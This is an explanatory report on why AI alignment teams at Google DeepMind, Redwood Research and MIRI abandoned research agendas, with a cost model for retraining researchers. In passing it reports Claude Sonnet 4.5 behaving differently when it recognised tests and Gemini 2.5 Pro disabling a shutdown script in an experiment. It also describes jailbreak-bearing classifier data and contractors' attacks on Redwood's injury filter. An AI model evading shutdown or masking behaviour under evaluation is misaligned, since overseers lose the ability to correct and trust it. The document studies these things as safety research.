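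The team mostly judged its SAEs by their reconstruction error for a given number of active features, but it was unclear how small the error needed to be. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, warned that replacing one layer's activations with an SAE's reconstruction made a model predict text much worse, about as badly as if it had been trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Neel Nanda, who runs the DeepMind team, replied that researchers did not know how to evaluate an SAE's quality.

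*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) points out that SAEs can produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. A convincing name for a feature therefore doesn't prove that the network learned it. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about the change of agenda, Nanda (2025) said he didn't think he had learned much in the first half of 2024.

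### The harmful-intent test

The team then looked for a task that mattered to people outside interpretability, on which it could compare SAEs with a well-made simple method. In *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025) chose the task of detecting prompts in which a user wants help with something harmful.

The simple method was a linear probe, which multiplies each activation by a weight learned from prompts labelled as harmful or harmless, then adds up the results. The SAE version used features instead of activations, with at most 50 features and sometimes only one. The team expected the linear probe to do better on familiar kinds of prompt. It expected the SAE version to do better on unfamiliar ones, because a classifier that relies on a few meaningful concepts, such as violence, should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns in the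 training data.

The team trained the classifiers on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 1,014 similar ones and 3,850 unfamiliar ones. Some of the harmful prompts included a jailbreak, which is text meant to trick a model into complying. The unfamiliar set used different jailbreaks from the training set. Other prompts only looked harmful, such as those that quoted a dangerous request but asked only how many words it contained.

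The score was the chance that a classifier would rank a randomly chosen harmful prompt above a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing would score 0.5. The linear probe scored 1.0 on familiar prompts and about 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. Classifiers using a single SAE feature did worse. Those using five or more were nearly perfect on familiar prompts, but their scores fell more than the linear probe's on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted.

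Poor SAEs might have caused the gap, since the existing ones had not been trained on the model's own replies in conversations. Retraining them on such replies narrowed the gap but did not close it. The team also trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations. On unfamiliar prompts, it scored lower than a probe on the real activations, by 0.048 with the original SAEs and 0.039 with the retrained ones. If those figures are on the same scale as the 0.999, using the reconstruction raised the share of pairs ranked wrongly from one in 1,000 to about one in 20 with the original SAEs and one in 25 with the retrained ones. The SAEs had evidently lost some of the information that the task needed.

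SAEs had almost no room to beat a score of 0.999 on this test, so the best realistic outcome was a tie. The team had also used SAEs to clean the data beforehand. One of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts seemed to detect question marks, because only the harmless prompts included questions. Removing such clues probably made the linear probe better on unfamiliar prompts. The team thinks it could plausibly have found them without SAEs, given more time.

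Smith and colleagues found the result disheartening but did not think it justified a change of direction on its own. Other groups had also reported disappointing results when they used SAEs to classify text, make models forget dangerous knowledge or steer model behavior, and most of the clear successes were on rather niche tasks. Given all this evidence, the team decided to stop prioritizing research on understanding and improving SAEs, at least in the short term. It still expected SAEs to be useful in some situations but thought the field had somewhat over-invested in them.

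### Was the test about SAEs?

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, argued that the team had tested whether classifiers generalize better to unfamiliar prompts when they depend on a few understandable concepts, rather than anything particular to SAEs. That hypothesis could be false even if SAEs were perfect, with a clear feature for every concept in the model. If a plain classifier works well enough, interpretability as a whole is less necessary than people thought.

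Nanda answered that many results had changed his mind, and that this one was only the most "emotionally salient". He also thought that people who justify SAEs by their usefulness should expect them to work on tasks that matter, such as detecting harmful intent. He would have been happy if SAEs had come close, but the size of the gap suggested to him that they had not found the right concept, either because the model has no single concept of harmful intent or because the SAEs were poor.

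Marks seems right about the team's main prediction. The team admitted it had become much less sure whether even an ideal SAE should beat a linear probe on unfamiliar data. But his objection doesn't apply to the probe trained on reconstructions, which could use everything the SAE had kept. That probe's lower score is evidence against those SAEs whether or not relying on a few concepts helps.

Marks also thought the team had picked the wrong kind of task. He expects interpretability to be most useful when no available data can separate what a model should learn from what it shouldn't. For instance, if every nurse in a set of biographies is a woman, a classifier might learn to detect gender instead of profession. Marks and colleagues had used SAE features to remove such a gender shortcut without any examples that isolated gender. Deleting gendered words later turned out to work well too, and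 Marks accepts that this makes the result less impressive. Another participant in the discussion doubted that the problem would come up often, because people willing to put great effort into interpretability could put the same effort into collecting better data.

By the end, the two sides disagreed less than they had first seemed to. Marks agreed that anyone who had expected SAEs to give a complete and accurate list of a model's concepts had a lot to reconsider. He had never expected that himself and had treated SAEs as a rough way to group activations.

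### Pragmatic interpretability

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published on 1 December 2025, the team went further and gave up the aim of completely reverse-engineering networks. It called the new agenda pragmatic interpretability. A project now starts from a real goal, such as preventing future models from acting differently during tests. The researchers then choose a proxy task that they can measure in today's models and that should track progress towards the goal. They first try the methods that take the least effort. Open-ended exploration is still allowed, but after about two weeks they check whether it has produced anything useful.

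| | 2024 | From December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | A near-complete account of how a model works | Progress on particular safety problems |
| Sign of progress | Lower reconstruction error with few active features | Success on a proxy task |
| Usual methods | Mainly SAEs | Prompts, the model's written reasoning, steering and probes, with complex tools only if those fail |
| Scope | Using a model's internals to understand it | Anything that uses a model's internals or explains its behaviour |

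The team's main example was Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misaligned behaviour. The measured rate of misaligned behaviour was 0%, because the model had become good at recognizing tests. Researchers calculated the difference between its activations on a prompt about being tested and its activations on a prompt about talking to a real user. They then subtracted that difference from the activations while the model ran, a technique called steering, and the rate rose to about 8%. SAEs did no better than this simple method. Steering could itself have caused some of the misaligned behaviour, but the DeepMind team thinks that is unlikely.

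The team's own example was even simpler. In an experiment, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was working through maths problems and sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down. The team read the model's written reasoning, which suggested it was confused about whether to finish the problems or allow the shutdown. When the team changed the prompt to state that shutdown took priority, the model always complied.

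Google DeepMind argues that interpretability researchers still have an advantage on such problems because they know how to work with a model's internals and have practice testing rival explanations when nobody knows the right answer. They also have tools, including SAEs, that can suggest explanations no one had thought of. The examples only partly support this. The Sonnet work required skill with internals, but another team did it. The Gemini investigation required careful experiments but no access to internals, so a good experimenter from another field could probably have done it. Nobody has compared how well interpretability researchers and others do on the same problems.

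### Skills the team kept

Most of this change is what Gautheron calls conversion, applying existing knowledge to a new question, rather than displacement. The team was already familiar with probes, steering and experiments on activations. The knowledge that lost the most value was narrower, such as how to keep an SAE's features from going unused during training.

Even that knowledge was still useful. Later in December, the team released a larger collection of tools, described in Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*. It included SAEs for every layer of Gemma 3 models with up to 27 billion parameters, although the team noted that it no longer prioritized fundamental research on such tools. Some of the work may have begun before the new agenda, so the release could reflect old commitments as much as current priorities.

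The team also kept most of its contacts. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* shares six of its eight authors with the March report, and the team kept the same employer and published on the same forums. Its papers would probably score low on Hill and colleagues' measure of pivot size, because they still draw on much of the same literature. The team's aim changed far more than its skills did. Individuals changed topics to different degrees. Arthur Conmy, who signed both posts, had already written in the March discussion that he now did little mechanistic interpretability and worked mostly on evaluations and other uses of model internals.

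Nobody has published a comparison of the team's output or impact before and after the move, so how much the team lost by switching is unknown. Counting papers might be misleading, because the new agenda encourages work that could be valuable without leading to a paper, such as an investigation that helps a company test a model before release.

The team has been frank about its attachment to its old methods. In March it compared itself to someone with a hammer looking for a nail. In December it admitted to a "strong bias" towards fancy, intellectually satisfying techniques, and wrote that it didn't much care whether it kept the name "Mechanistic Interpretability Team". NASA's solution seekers talked similarly. But the DeepMind researchers wrote this after changing course, so it is poor evidence of how attached they were before. Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda in 2025, describes full understanding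 as a vision that Nanda "once dreamed of", which suggests that changing course meant giving up a goal he valued.

Attachment to sparse autoencoders may have delayed the team's test of them more than its response to the results. Linear probes were already a standard method in 2024, so the team could have run a comparison like this one months earlier. It now calls its approach in that period a significant tactical error. The team changed priorities quickly once it had the results.

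### What other teams did

Most of the field had probably not followed DeepMind by the end of 2025. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) estimated that pragmatic interpretability had the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time researchers, while Wiblin counted hundreds of people in mechanistic interpretability. Four days after DeepMind's announcement, Gao (2025) argued in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* for continuing to seek full understanding, citing progress in finding simpler circuits (groups of connected units that carry out a task) that still faithfully describe what a network does.

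Anthropic's team made a similar move later. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reported on 3 December 2026 that over the previous year the team had shifted from trying to decompose models completely to work likely to help with safety within 18 months. The reasons Lindsey gives have more to do with new demand than with disappointment. The company needs to explain real cases of misbehaviour, and newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading that reasoning may reveal less. This matters for DeepMind's agenda too, because its Gemini investigation relied on written reasoning. If such methods become less effective, skill in analysing model internals will be more valuable.

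Some researchers kept the aim of translating activations but replaced the SAE. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) trained one model to describe activations in ordinary language and another to rebuild the activations from the description. AI agents with this tool did better than agents using the comparison methods on a benchmark that has them investigate a deliberately misaligned model. Kantamneni had earlier found that SAE classifiers rarely beat simple ones. Marks also co-wrote the 2026 paper.

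### The return to neurons

In October 2026 Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, an interpretability company, raised a different challenge to SAEs. His paper *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argued that single neurons are mostly understandable, so researchers don't need to untangle a network before studying it. A preliminary audit of one open language model treated the positive and negative sides of each neuron's activity as separate "poles". About 90% of the poles had one main role, and about 7% had two related roles. The exact figures depend on the cutoff below which activations are ignored and on what counts as one role.

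Cammarata had helped create the belief that networks are tangled. In 2019 Cammarata and a colleague, Chris Olah, found that a car detector in an image network fed into neurons for dogs. They concluded that the network was storing "car" across unrelated neurons for later layers to recover. Cammarata now thinks they misread it, because nothing later in the network recovers the combination. Many neurons that seem to mix unrelated things developed in small steps. For example, one that began by detecting the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself".

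Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, reached a similar view at Anthropic by looking at what a neuron adds to a model's output instead of what activates it. One neuron responds to two seemingly unrelated things, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the Gospel writer John, but in both cases it makes the model more likely to write "John". In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

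Understandable neurons don't necessarily make a whole model understandable. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in one model, and its prediction error rose by only 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested 23 open models, allowing the same rise in error. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the largest needed about twenty times as many neurons for each token. A complete explanation of what a model does would therefore get longer as models grow, even if every neuron were understandable.

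*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that neurons usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, much as SAEs had in 2025. Neurons did better than keyword searches, steered models about as well as trained methods did, and helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. Unlike SAEs, they need no extra training, so they may be worth using even where they are no more accurate.

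### Inertia or disagreement

Whether continued work on SAEs was reasonable depends on its purpose. The DeepMind team found SAEs useful for generating explanations that nobody had thought of, so the evidence supported using them for that. The team also encouraged work on SAEs' known flaws and praised a new kind of SAE that had reduced two of them. Work done after March 2025 to lower reconstruction error for its own sake is harder to defend, because nobody had shown how much a lower error would help with any task.

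Researchers also disagreed about what interpretability is for, which the test could not settle. Marks guessed that only about 35% of its value lies in finding unexpected problems, and thought the DeepMind team put nearly all of it there. One critic of the December announcement argued that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance what their theories would be good for, and that asking researchers to do so steers them away from deep discoveries. The team agrees that part of the field should do open-ended work, but thinks that too many people already choose it because they enjoy it. Both positions can be sensible under Kitcher's argument about dividing researchers among methods, since the value of adding one more person to an agenda depends on how many already work on it.

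Two researchers' later choices also count against inertia in their own cases. In the March 2025 discussion, Tom McGrath of Goodfire defended the broader approach behind SAEs but wrote that "we're attached to the end goal, not the details of methodology". He later co-wrote the paper on neurons with Tigges. Cammarata had to publicly withdraw the interpretation of a well-known finding to make the case for returning to neurons, which makes loyalty to an old topic a less likely explanation for the return. Inertia remains a possible explanation for the many researchers who continued with SAEs without saying why.

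## Redwood Research and MIRI: two organizations that dropped their research agendas

Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers could change agenda without changing employer, but at a small nonprofit, giving up an agenda can put everybody's job in doubt. Redwood Research and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), two alignment nonprofits in Berkeley, California, each changed agenda as a whole organization. Redwood tried two agendas between 2021 and 2023 before settling on a third, and kept running experiments with AI models throughout. MIRI gave up its main line of research in 2020 and later prioritized policy and public communication over technical work.

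### Redwood's injury filter

Redwood began its first alignment project in mid-2021 with six or seven staff. It wanted to use adversarial training (training a model on inputs that make it fail) to build a system that, as far as anyone could tell, never made a certain kind of mistake. Good average behaviour is not enough for an AI system that could cause a catastrophe with a single action.

*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix et al., 2022) used injuries in fiction as a harmless stand-in for a catastrophe. A language model was given three sentences of a story and wrote a fourth, in which no character was supposed to be injured. A second model, the classifier, estimated the chance that the new sentence introduced an injury, and a filter rejected every sentence that scored above a threshold. Any injury that got past the filter counted as a failure.

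The team attacked the classifier in three ways and added the resulting passages to its training data:

- Paid contractors wrote passages that described injuries but that the classifier scored as safe. This round produced 1,492 training passages.
- The language model GPT-3 paraphrased the contractors' passages, which produced 12,514 more.
- Contractors rewrote passages with a software tool, which produced another 4,904. The tool highlighted the words that most affected the score. When a contractor clicked on a word, it listed replacements, starting with those that lowered the score most.

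Before this training, contractors needed an average of 13 minutes to get an injury past the classifier with the tool, and 20 minutes without it. Afterwards they needed 26 minutes with the tool and 44 without it. The 44-minute figure is rough, with an uncertainty range of 31 to 67 minutes.

So attacks took about twice as long, but a contractor could still beat the filter in half an hour, which is far from never failing. On 100,033 new ordinary passages, the filter missed two of the 2,447 that described injuries, both before and after adversarial training. With so few misses, the test could not have detected a moderate improvement. Ziegler and colleagues attribute much of the filter's reliability to its very strict threshold, which was an estimated 0.2% chance of injury. That threshold also made the filter reject about a quarter of the harmless sentences, but people who compared the system's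 stories with unfiltered ones found the two about equally good.

Redwood's first public account of the project made it sound more successful than it was. In *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*, recorded in 2025, Shlegeris and Greenblatt, who lead Redwood, recall that several people complained, including Holden Karnofsky, who was on Redwood's board. The team then published a second account, saying that the tone of the first had been too positive and that they regretted giving a misleading impression. Shlegeris says he had felt pressure to make Redwood look competent because it was competing with Anthropic for staff.

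The second account also reported new failures. After about 40 minutes with the tool, one of Redwood's leaders had produced a passage in which a character's eyes explode. The classifier gave it a 0.10% chance of describing an injury, low enough to pass the filter. The classifier had learned very little from the contractors' work. With an ordinary cutoff of 50%, it labelled as harmless more than 99% of the passages made with the tool and held back for checking, although most of them described injuries.

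Even so, the team did not think it had shown that adversarial training fails. The team had told contractors to push the score as low as they could, so they mostly wrote borderline cases, and the training data contained few glaring ones. The team also updated the classifier only once while collecting the last set of passages, so contractors could reuse the same tricks. The classifier was small, and probably missed some injuries because it didn't understand the story. A better-run project might have come closer to the goal, so Redwood's disappointing result was only weak evidence against the method.

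### From adversarial training to AI control

Redwood started its second agenda before it knew how the first would turn out. In late 2021 its leaders thought the injury project had gone well, and they divided the staff between adversarial training and interpretability. Shlegeris wanted to work on interpretability partly because he considered himself good at inventing mathematical concepts. He now thinks this was a poor reason, since that skill turned out not to matter much for the research. Redwood had ten staff in October 2021, and its leaders hoped to double the technical staff every six months. By mid-2022 about 20 people worked there, including interns.

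The adversarial training team moved on to simpler tasks that a computer could check without contractors. After several months it had made less progress than it wanted, and stopped. An outside adviser thought it could have decided to stop after a month or two. The adviser attributed some of the delay to unfamiliarity with earlier research, a retraining cost, because the team had once been stuck for weeks on what was essentially a standard problem. Redwood's leaders accept that they made important mistakes in the original project, but say they had reviewed the literature and consulted experts before starting it.

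Doubts about interpretability grew in late 2022. Redwood had developed a way to score how much of a network's behaviour an explanation accounts for, and explanations proposed by other researchers got unimpressive scores. Greenblatt had meanwhile studied how small language models choose between "is" and "was", and found many overlapping rules of thumb that he could not reduce to a short description. That December, during a week's break in a course that Redwood was teaching, Shlegeris reconsidered the agenda and became much more sceptical. In 2023 Greenblatt and Shlegeris looked for problems where access to a model's internals would help. Simple methods often did better than their complicated ones, as DeepMind's team would also find with sparse autoencoders two years later.

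Redwood's current agenda grew out of a conversation in 2023 about what a company should do if it had to make powerful AI safe immediately. Greenblatt spent two weeks on the question, then two months. This work led to AI control, research on preventing AI systems from doing serious harm even if they are misaligned. The first paper came out in late 2023, about two and a half years after the injury project began and a year after the doubts about interpretability became serious.

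Few of Redwood's staff stayed through the whole change of agenda. When Redwood wrote that paper, it had four full-time staff. Some of those who had left had only held temporary posts. Everyone working on adversarial training had left, mainly because the project was going badly, and so had several people who were keen on interpretability. Shlegeris says that often both he and the researcher partly wanted the departure. The leaders also considered closing Redwood and joining AI companies, and they told staff who asked that they had no job security. Eventually only Shlegeris and Greenblatt remained. They then hired again, and by mid-2025 Redwood had 12 full-time staff, almost all of whom had joined for the new agenda.

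Greenblatt's record shows that a capable generalist can change research topics several times in a short period. He came to Redwood in December 2021 to help teach a three-week machine learning course, then worked on the theory of adversarial training, on interpretability and on AI control, all within two years. The changes still meant losing some work, as the theory came to nothing and he never published most of his interpretability research.

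It is unclear how much faster his experience made the new research. The first paper on AI control took two or three people about four months. Its sequel took 16 or 17 months, partly because the staff were less experienced and had other projects, and partly because the first experiment had been unusually easy to set up. Shlegeris mainly regrets the size of the injury project. He wishes Redwood had begun with a one-month project, because it would have learned the same lessons about doing research and had much less to abandon.

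### The research line MIRI gave up in 2020

MIRI has changed direction more often than Redwood Research, and over a longer period. Eliezer Yudkowsky and two others founded it in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible. Yudkowsky then concluded that such an AI would not automatically be moral, and around 2003 the organization turned to alignment. From 2013 it focused on Agent Foundations, theoretical research on what it means for a system to reason and pursue goals.

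In 2017 MIRI began a new line of research that involved more engineering. Its leaders hoped to find a basis for AI that would be easier to align than today's neural networks. They kept most of the work private and hired staff for it. MIRI (2019) reported that it had added eight research staff in two years and would have 20 in total by February 2020.

In December 2020, Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, wrote in *2020 Updates and Strategy* that the project had "largely failed". He meant that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. He did not know whether they had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard or the underlying theory was wrong. Outsiders can't tell either, because the research was private.

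The two people who led the project gave up on it after about three years and said so publicly, although Barry Staw's experiment on escalation of commitment would suggest that they were the most likely to continue. A lack of money does not seem to have forced them to stop. MIRI spent a little over $7.4 million in 2020, expected to spend about as much or somewhat less in 2021, and had enough support to skip its usual winter fundraiser.

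According to MIRI, some staff left because the organization was moving away from work that particularly suited them, others tried to rescue the project, and the rest turned to new experiments. MIRI doesn't say how many did each. Shlegeris had also worked on the project. The podcast Clearer Thinking introduces him as a former MIRI researcher who went on to lead interpretability research at Redwood. MIRI later helped set up office space for Redwood and other organizations, and it often suggested Redwood to engineers and researchers who didn't fit MIRI's own unusual research.

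MIRI took much longer to find something else to do than to announce the failure. Its leaders were pessimistic about nearly every alignment proposal from other groups, so they had no obvious agenda to join. Redwood, by contrast, had been able to start on interpretability with unpublished work that Anthropic shared. MIRI spent 2021 and 2022 looking for a better plan, writing down its views and supporting its older research on a small scale.

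### From research to policy

MIRI chose its new direction in 2023 and announced it in January 2024. In its *2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, MIRI (2024) said that its first aim was now an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. Public communication would support that aim, and research would probably come third. As part of the change, Malo Bourgon moved from chief operating officer to chief executive.

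MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) gives two reasons why the organization dropped its research agenda: it had become more pessimistic that anyone would solve alignment in time, and relatively more hopeful that governments would agree to stop. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some of its staff more than they expected. In an autumn 2023 poll, most of its researchers estimated when AI would match humans across the board, and the median estimate was nine years. The public and policymakers had also been more receptive than MIRI expected. An article by Yudkowsky was the most read page on *TIME*'s website for a week, and the heads of three leading AI companies had signed a statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority.

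In a note to the announcement, a MIRI colleague named Lisa disagreed, arguing that research was MIRI's greater strength in the medium to long term. She wanted more technical work that regulators could use, such as research on safety standards, some of it drawing on the experience of the Agent Foundations researchers. A reader objected to the pessimism itself, arguing that only about 10 to 20 people had ever tried an original approach to alignment, many of them with similar assumptions, so their lack of success was weak evidence about whether the problem could be solved in ten years.

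The Agent Foundations team left MIRI at the end of June 2024. According to MIRI's newsletter that month, Soares and Yudkowsky had set up the team but no longer expected its kind of work to produce significant results in time. Senior staff considered giving the team a different focus, or making it an independent group that would raise its own money under MIRI's legal umbrella, but decided to part ways. The researchers planned to continue independently.

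The team lost research time as well as salaries in the separation. That August, team member Abram Demski wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that discussions about the decision, and then grant and job applications, had taken up much of the research time in the first six months of the year. Demski had by then been out of work for a little over a month and had not found funding.

MIRI hired people with other skills to build up a communications team and start a Technical Governance Team, which advises governments on AI rules. It hired Daniel Filan, a podcast host, as a technical writer to make the governance team's research clear to its audiences. At the end of 2024 MIRI was still setting up new teams and had enough money in reserve for just over two years. The change took three and a half years, from the statement of failure to the departure of the Agent Foundations team.

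### Failed research and shorter deadlines

Redwood dropped research agendas mostly because the research went badly, while MIRI increasingly did so because its leaders had changed their minds about the world.

| Change | What the research had shown | Changed views of AI or politics |
|---|---|---|
| Redwood drops adversarial training | The filter still failed, and simpler tasks went slowly | None reported |
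| Redwood turns away from interpretability, 2022–23 | Explanations scored poorly, and simple methods often did better | Little, beyond more thought about which safety problems needed it |
| MIRI drops its 2017 line, 2020 | Slow progress, for unknown reasons | The work seemed too slow for the time left |
| MIRI puts policy first, 2023 | Not much progress in the field, but no specific failure | GPT-4 impressed staff, and governments seemed more willing to act |
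| MIRI's Agent Foundations team leaves, 2024 | No specific failure, and MIRI praised the work | Leaders expected too little time for results |

A shorter deadline can make research less valuable even if nobody has learned anything new about the research itself. Suppose a theory needs 15 years to become useful. If a researcher thinks there is a 60% chance of having that long, and a new AI model lowers the estimate to 20%, the theory is worth a third as much to them as before, though it is just as likely to be right. A colleague who still expects to have 30 years could reasonably continue the same work.

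MIRI's decision in 2020 falls between the two kinds. Soares wrote that the field was "working under a deadline", so slow progress counted against the project more than it would have in ordinary mathematics. If the field had had several more decades, the same three years might have looked like a normal start. The decision is therefore weaker evidence against the research than the words "largely failed" suggest.

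The distinction also affects what a researcher should do next. A researcher whose method failed has a reason to try another one. But if the deadline has moved closer, every slow line of research loses value, including ones the researcher might otherwise have switched to. MIRI's leaders concluded that almost no technical work would produce results soon enough unless governments gave researchers more time, which is why they looked for work so far from their old field.

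One commenter on the team's departure pointed out a tension in that conclusion. A pause in AI development is useful because it gives researchers more time, so an organization that campaigns for one has a reason to keep long-term research alive. Rob Bensinger of MIRI replied that the organization still sponsored some alignment research and expected to sponsor more, but that its leaders did not have enough hope in Agent Foundations in particular.

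### Near moves and distant ones

The people who stayed at Redwood applied general skills to a new question. Each agenda required them to program, run experiments on language models and check whether a simple method worked as well as a complicated one. In Gautheron's terms, this is conversion. MIRI's change was closer to displacement, because a proof about idealized reasoning is of little use in drafting a law or speaking to a senator. A reader of the post announcing the change (MIRI, 2024) asked whether staff chosen for technical knowledge and optimism about solving alignment could make the move, and the Agent Foundations team did not make it.

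The contrast is less sharp for individuals. Redwood's new work was close to its old work, but only its two leaders remained by the end of the switch, so transferable skills did not keep the team together. Those skills may have helped the people who left, though. One of the last three researchers went to Anthropic, where similar experience was in demand. At MIRI, some people did make the larger switch. Yudkowsky already had a public reputation and years of practice in arguing about the risks of AI, and Bourgon had run the organization's operations. Their experience was useful for the new work, even though the mathematics was not.

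Two organizations are too few to show how often such changes succeed or what organizations usually lose by making them. Nearly all the evidence comes from the organizations' own leaders, who choose what to report and have reasons to present the latest change as an improvement. Redwood's history comes from the two people who stayed and whose present agenda has done well. The people who left might describe the same years differently, and people whose nonprofit closed after its agenda failed would be less likely to record a podcast about it. MIRI's posts from the time are better evidence of its reasons than later memories would be, but they don't include how many people left after 2020 or where they went.

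Still, the departures show that an organization can drastically change its research agenda without its researchers changing topics. The Agent Foundations team planned to continue working on the same questions, so their next papers would probably have a low pivot size and avoid the pivot penalty. But they lost their salaries and their shared employer, and spent months applying for jobs. One person who was helping them find a new institutional home had at first thought the separation was a serious mistake. After talking to the team, this person decided they would be better off raising their own money and setting their own agenda than staying at an organization that had lost hope in their work.

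## Moving alignment researchers after a negative result: costs and alternatives

When a research agenda produces disappointing results, its leaders have to compare what its researchers would still achieve by staying with what they would achieve after retraining for other work. The comparison depends on how long retraining takes, how good the researchers become at the new work, and how much time they have left to do it.

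### A break-even rule

Suppose a researcher has *H* years in which their work can make a difference. If they stay on the old agenda, each year's work has a value of *v*(old), so the total is *v*(old) × *H*. If they move, they achieve nothing for the *T* years they spend retraining. A specialist in the new agenda would then achieve *v*(new) a year, but the newcomer always falls short of that by a fraction *p*, so their total is *v*(new) × (1 − *p*) × (*H* − *T*). Moving pays if

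*v*(new) / *v*(old) > *H* / ((1 − *p*)(*H* − *T*))

With six months of retraining (*T* = 0.5) and a lasting loss of 20% (*p* = 0.2), the new agenda has to be worth about 1.3 times as much per year as the old one if the researcher has ten years, 1.5 times if they have three, and 2.5 times if they have one. The last two columns of the table show the ratio when either the retraining time or the lasting loss is halved.

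| Years left | *T* = 0.5, *p* = 0.2 | *T* = 0.25, *p* = 0.2 | *T* = 0.5, *p* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.32 | 1.28 | 1.17 |
| 3 | 1.50 | 1.36 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 2.50 | 1.67 | 2.22 |

These inputs are illustrative, because nobody has measured *T* or *p* for alignment researchers. Six months falls between the two to three months that an unfamiliar field added to a Fields medalist's paper and the nine months it added to an ordinary mathematician's first paper.

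A negative result lowers *v*(old). Suppose two agendas looked equally valuable until a test halved the value of the old one. The ratio is now 2, so moving is worthwhile if the researcher has more than 16 months left. If the test had lowered the value by only a fifth, the ratio would be 1.25, and moving would never be worthwhile because the lasting 20% loss would cancel the gain.

The pivot penalty is a poor estimate of *p* because it covers only the papers in which researchers depart from their recent work, while *p* is meant to apply for as long as they stay on the new topic. Part of the penalty is also a selection effect, and citations don't count useful work that never becomes a paper. Across all papers, the hit rate is 70% lower for the largest pivots than for the smallest, and setting *p* to 0.7 on that basis would raise the three-year ratio from 1.5 to 4. For some people *p* may even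 be negative, since many physicists drew more citations after a lasting change of direction than before it.

### Short timelines and doubtful results

AI timelines are forecasts of when AI will match or surpass people at most kinds of work, including research. Someone who expects this soon has a small *H*, so retraining takes up more of the remaining time and a new agenda must offer a larger gain to justify moving. But the rule assumes that every year of work on an agenda has the same value, and some research is useful only once it is finished. Short timelines are therefore a reason to stay when both agendas give results every few months, but a reason to leave slow theoretical work that may not be finished in time, as MIRI's leaders did.

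Few people are sure how long they have. Suppose a researcher thinks that one year and ten years are equally likely. Staying gives an average of 5.5 years of work. Moving gives either half a year or nine and a half years after retraining, an average of 5. The ratio is then 5.5 / (0.8 × 5), or about 1.4. This is lower than 1.9, the average of the two separate ratios, because most of the work would happen in the ten-year case, so that case counts for more. If the researcher thinks a year of work would matter five times as much in the one-year case, the ratio rises to about 1.6.

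The negative result may also be wrong, or narrower than it looks. Suppose a team thinks there is a 70% chance that its method is nearly useless, worth 0.5 a year, and a 30% chance that the test was faulty and the method is worth 3. On average, the method is worth 1.25 a year. A new agenda is worth 2, so the ratio is 1.6, and moving is narrowly better under the rule if three years remain. But suppose the team could find out which possibility is true by repeating the test, which would take six months. The table shows what one researcher could expect to achieve in the three years, assuming they can return to the old method without relearning it.

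| Plan | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Stay whatever happens | 3.8 |
| Move now and never return | 4.0 |
| Start retraining now, but return if the new test rescues the method | 5.1 |
| Stay for six months, then move if the new test confirms the failure | 5.1 |

The two flexible plans are about equally good, and both are much better than an irreversible decision. A team needs people on both plans, some to repeat the test and others to find out what the new agenda requires, which is a good reason to move a few people first. If they need a year of retraining instead of six months, the others can take that into account before they follow. Splitting the team is less useful when several groups have already confirmed the failure, or when a better test would take years.

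### What training programmes report

MATS and ARENA, two programmes that prepare people for alignment research, publish detailed figures. MATS is a fellowship in which newcomers do research under an experienced mentor, and ARENA is a short course in the machine learning skills that AI safety work requires.

In summer 2026, MATS ran for 12 weeks and gave each fellow a $15,000 stipend and $12,000 for computing, along with housing and meals. The 10-week autumn programme offered a stipend of $5,000 a month and $8,000 a month for computing. Stipend and computing together cost roughly $27,000 to $30,000 per fellow, before housing, staff and mentors' time. Fellows can also apply for a funded extension of 6 to 12 months. About 2,200 people applied for the summer programme, and roughly 120 received offers.

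ARENA's five-week course in May and June 2026 had 571 applicants, of whom 27 started and 26 finished. Participants included people who had worked in epidemiology, neuroscience and particle physics. They spent one week on each of four subjects: the basics of neural networks, interpretability, reinforcement learning (training by reward) and tests of language models. They spent the fifth week on projects. On average, they thought they would have needed 9.6 weeks to learn the four weeks of taught material on their own. Their ratings of their own skill, out of 10, rose from 3.7 before the course to 6.4 after it in interpretability, and from 3.7 to 7.3 in testing models.

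An alignment researcher who changes agenda would need only part of this material. Participants estimated that they would have needed 1.3 weeks of self-study to learn to test models and 2.4 weeks to learn interpretability. Learning the basic methods of a neighbouring agenda would therefore take up a small part of the six months in the example. The researcher would presumably spend the rest learning to choose good problems and recognize misleading results, which a week-long course can't teach. Experienced interpretability researchers advise newcomers to spend at most a month on the basics and then learn from research projects that last a few days each.

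People from outside the field take longer. Some ARENA alumni go on to MATS, and someone who did both and then the full extension would spend 10 to 16 months in training, though much of that time would be research. But Nanda told 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organization, that people in a fast-growing field become some of its most experienced "extremely fast", and he attributed much of his own success to entering interpretability while it was tiny. A researcher who moves to an agenda with a ten-year literature can't expect to become one of its most experienced people as quickly.

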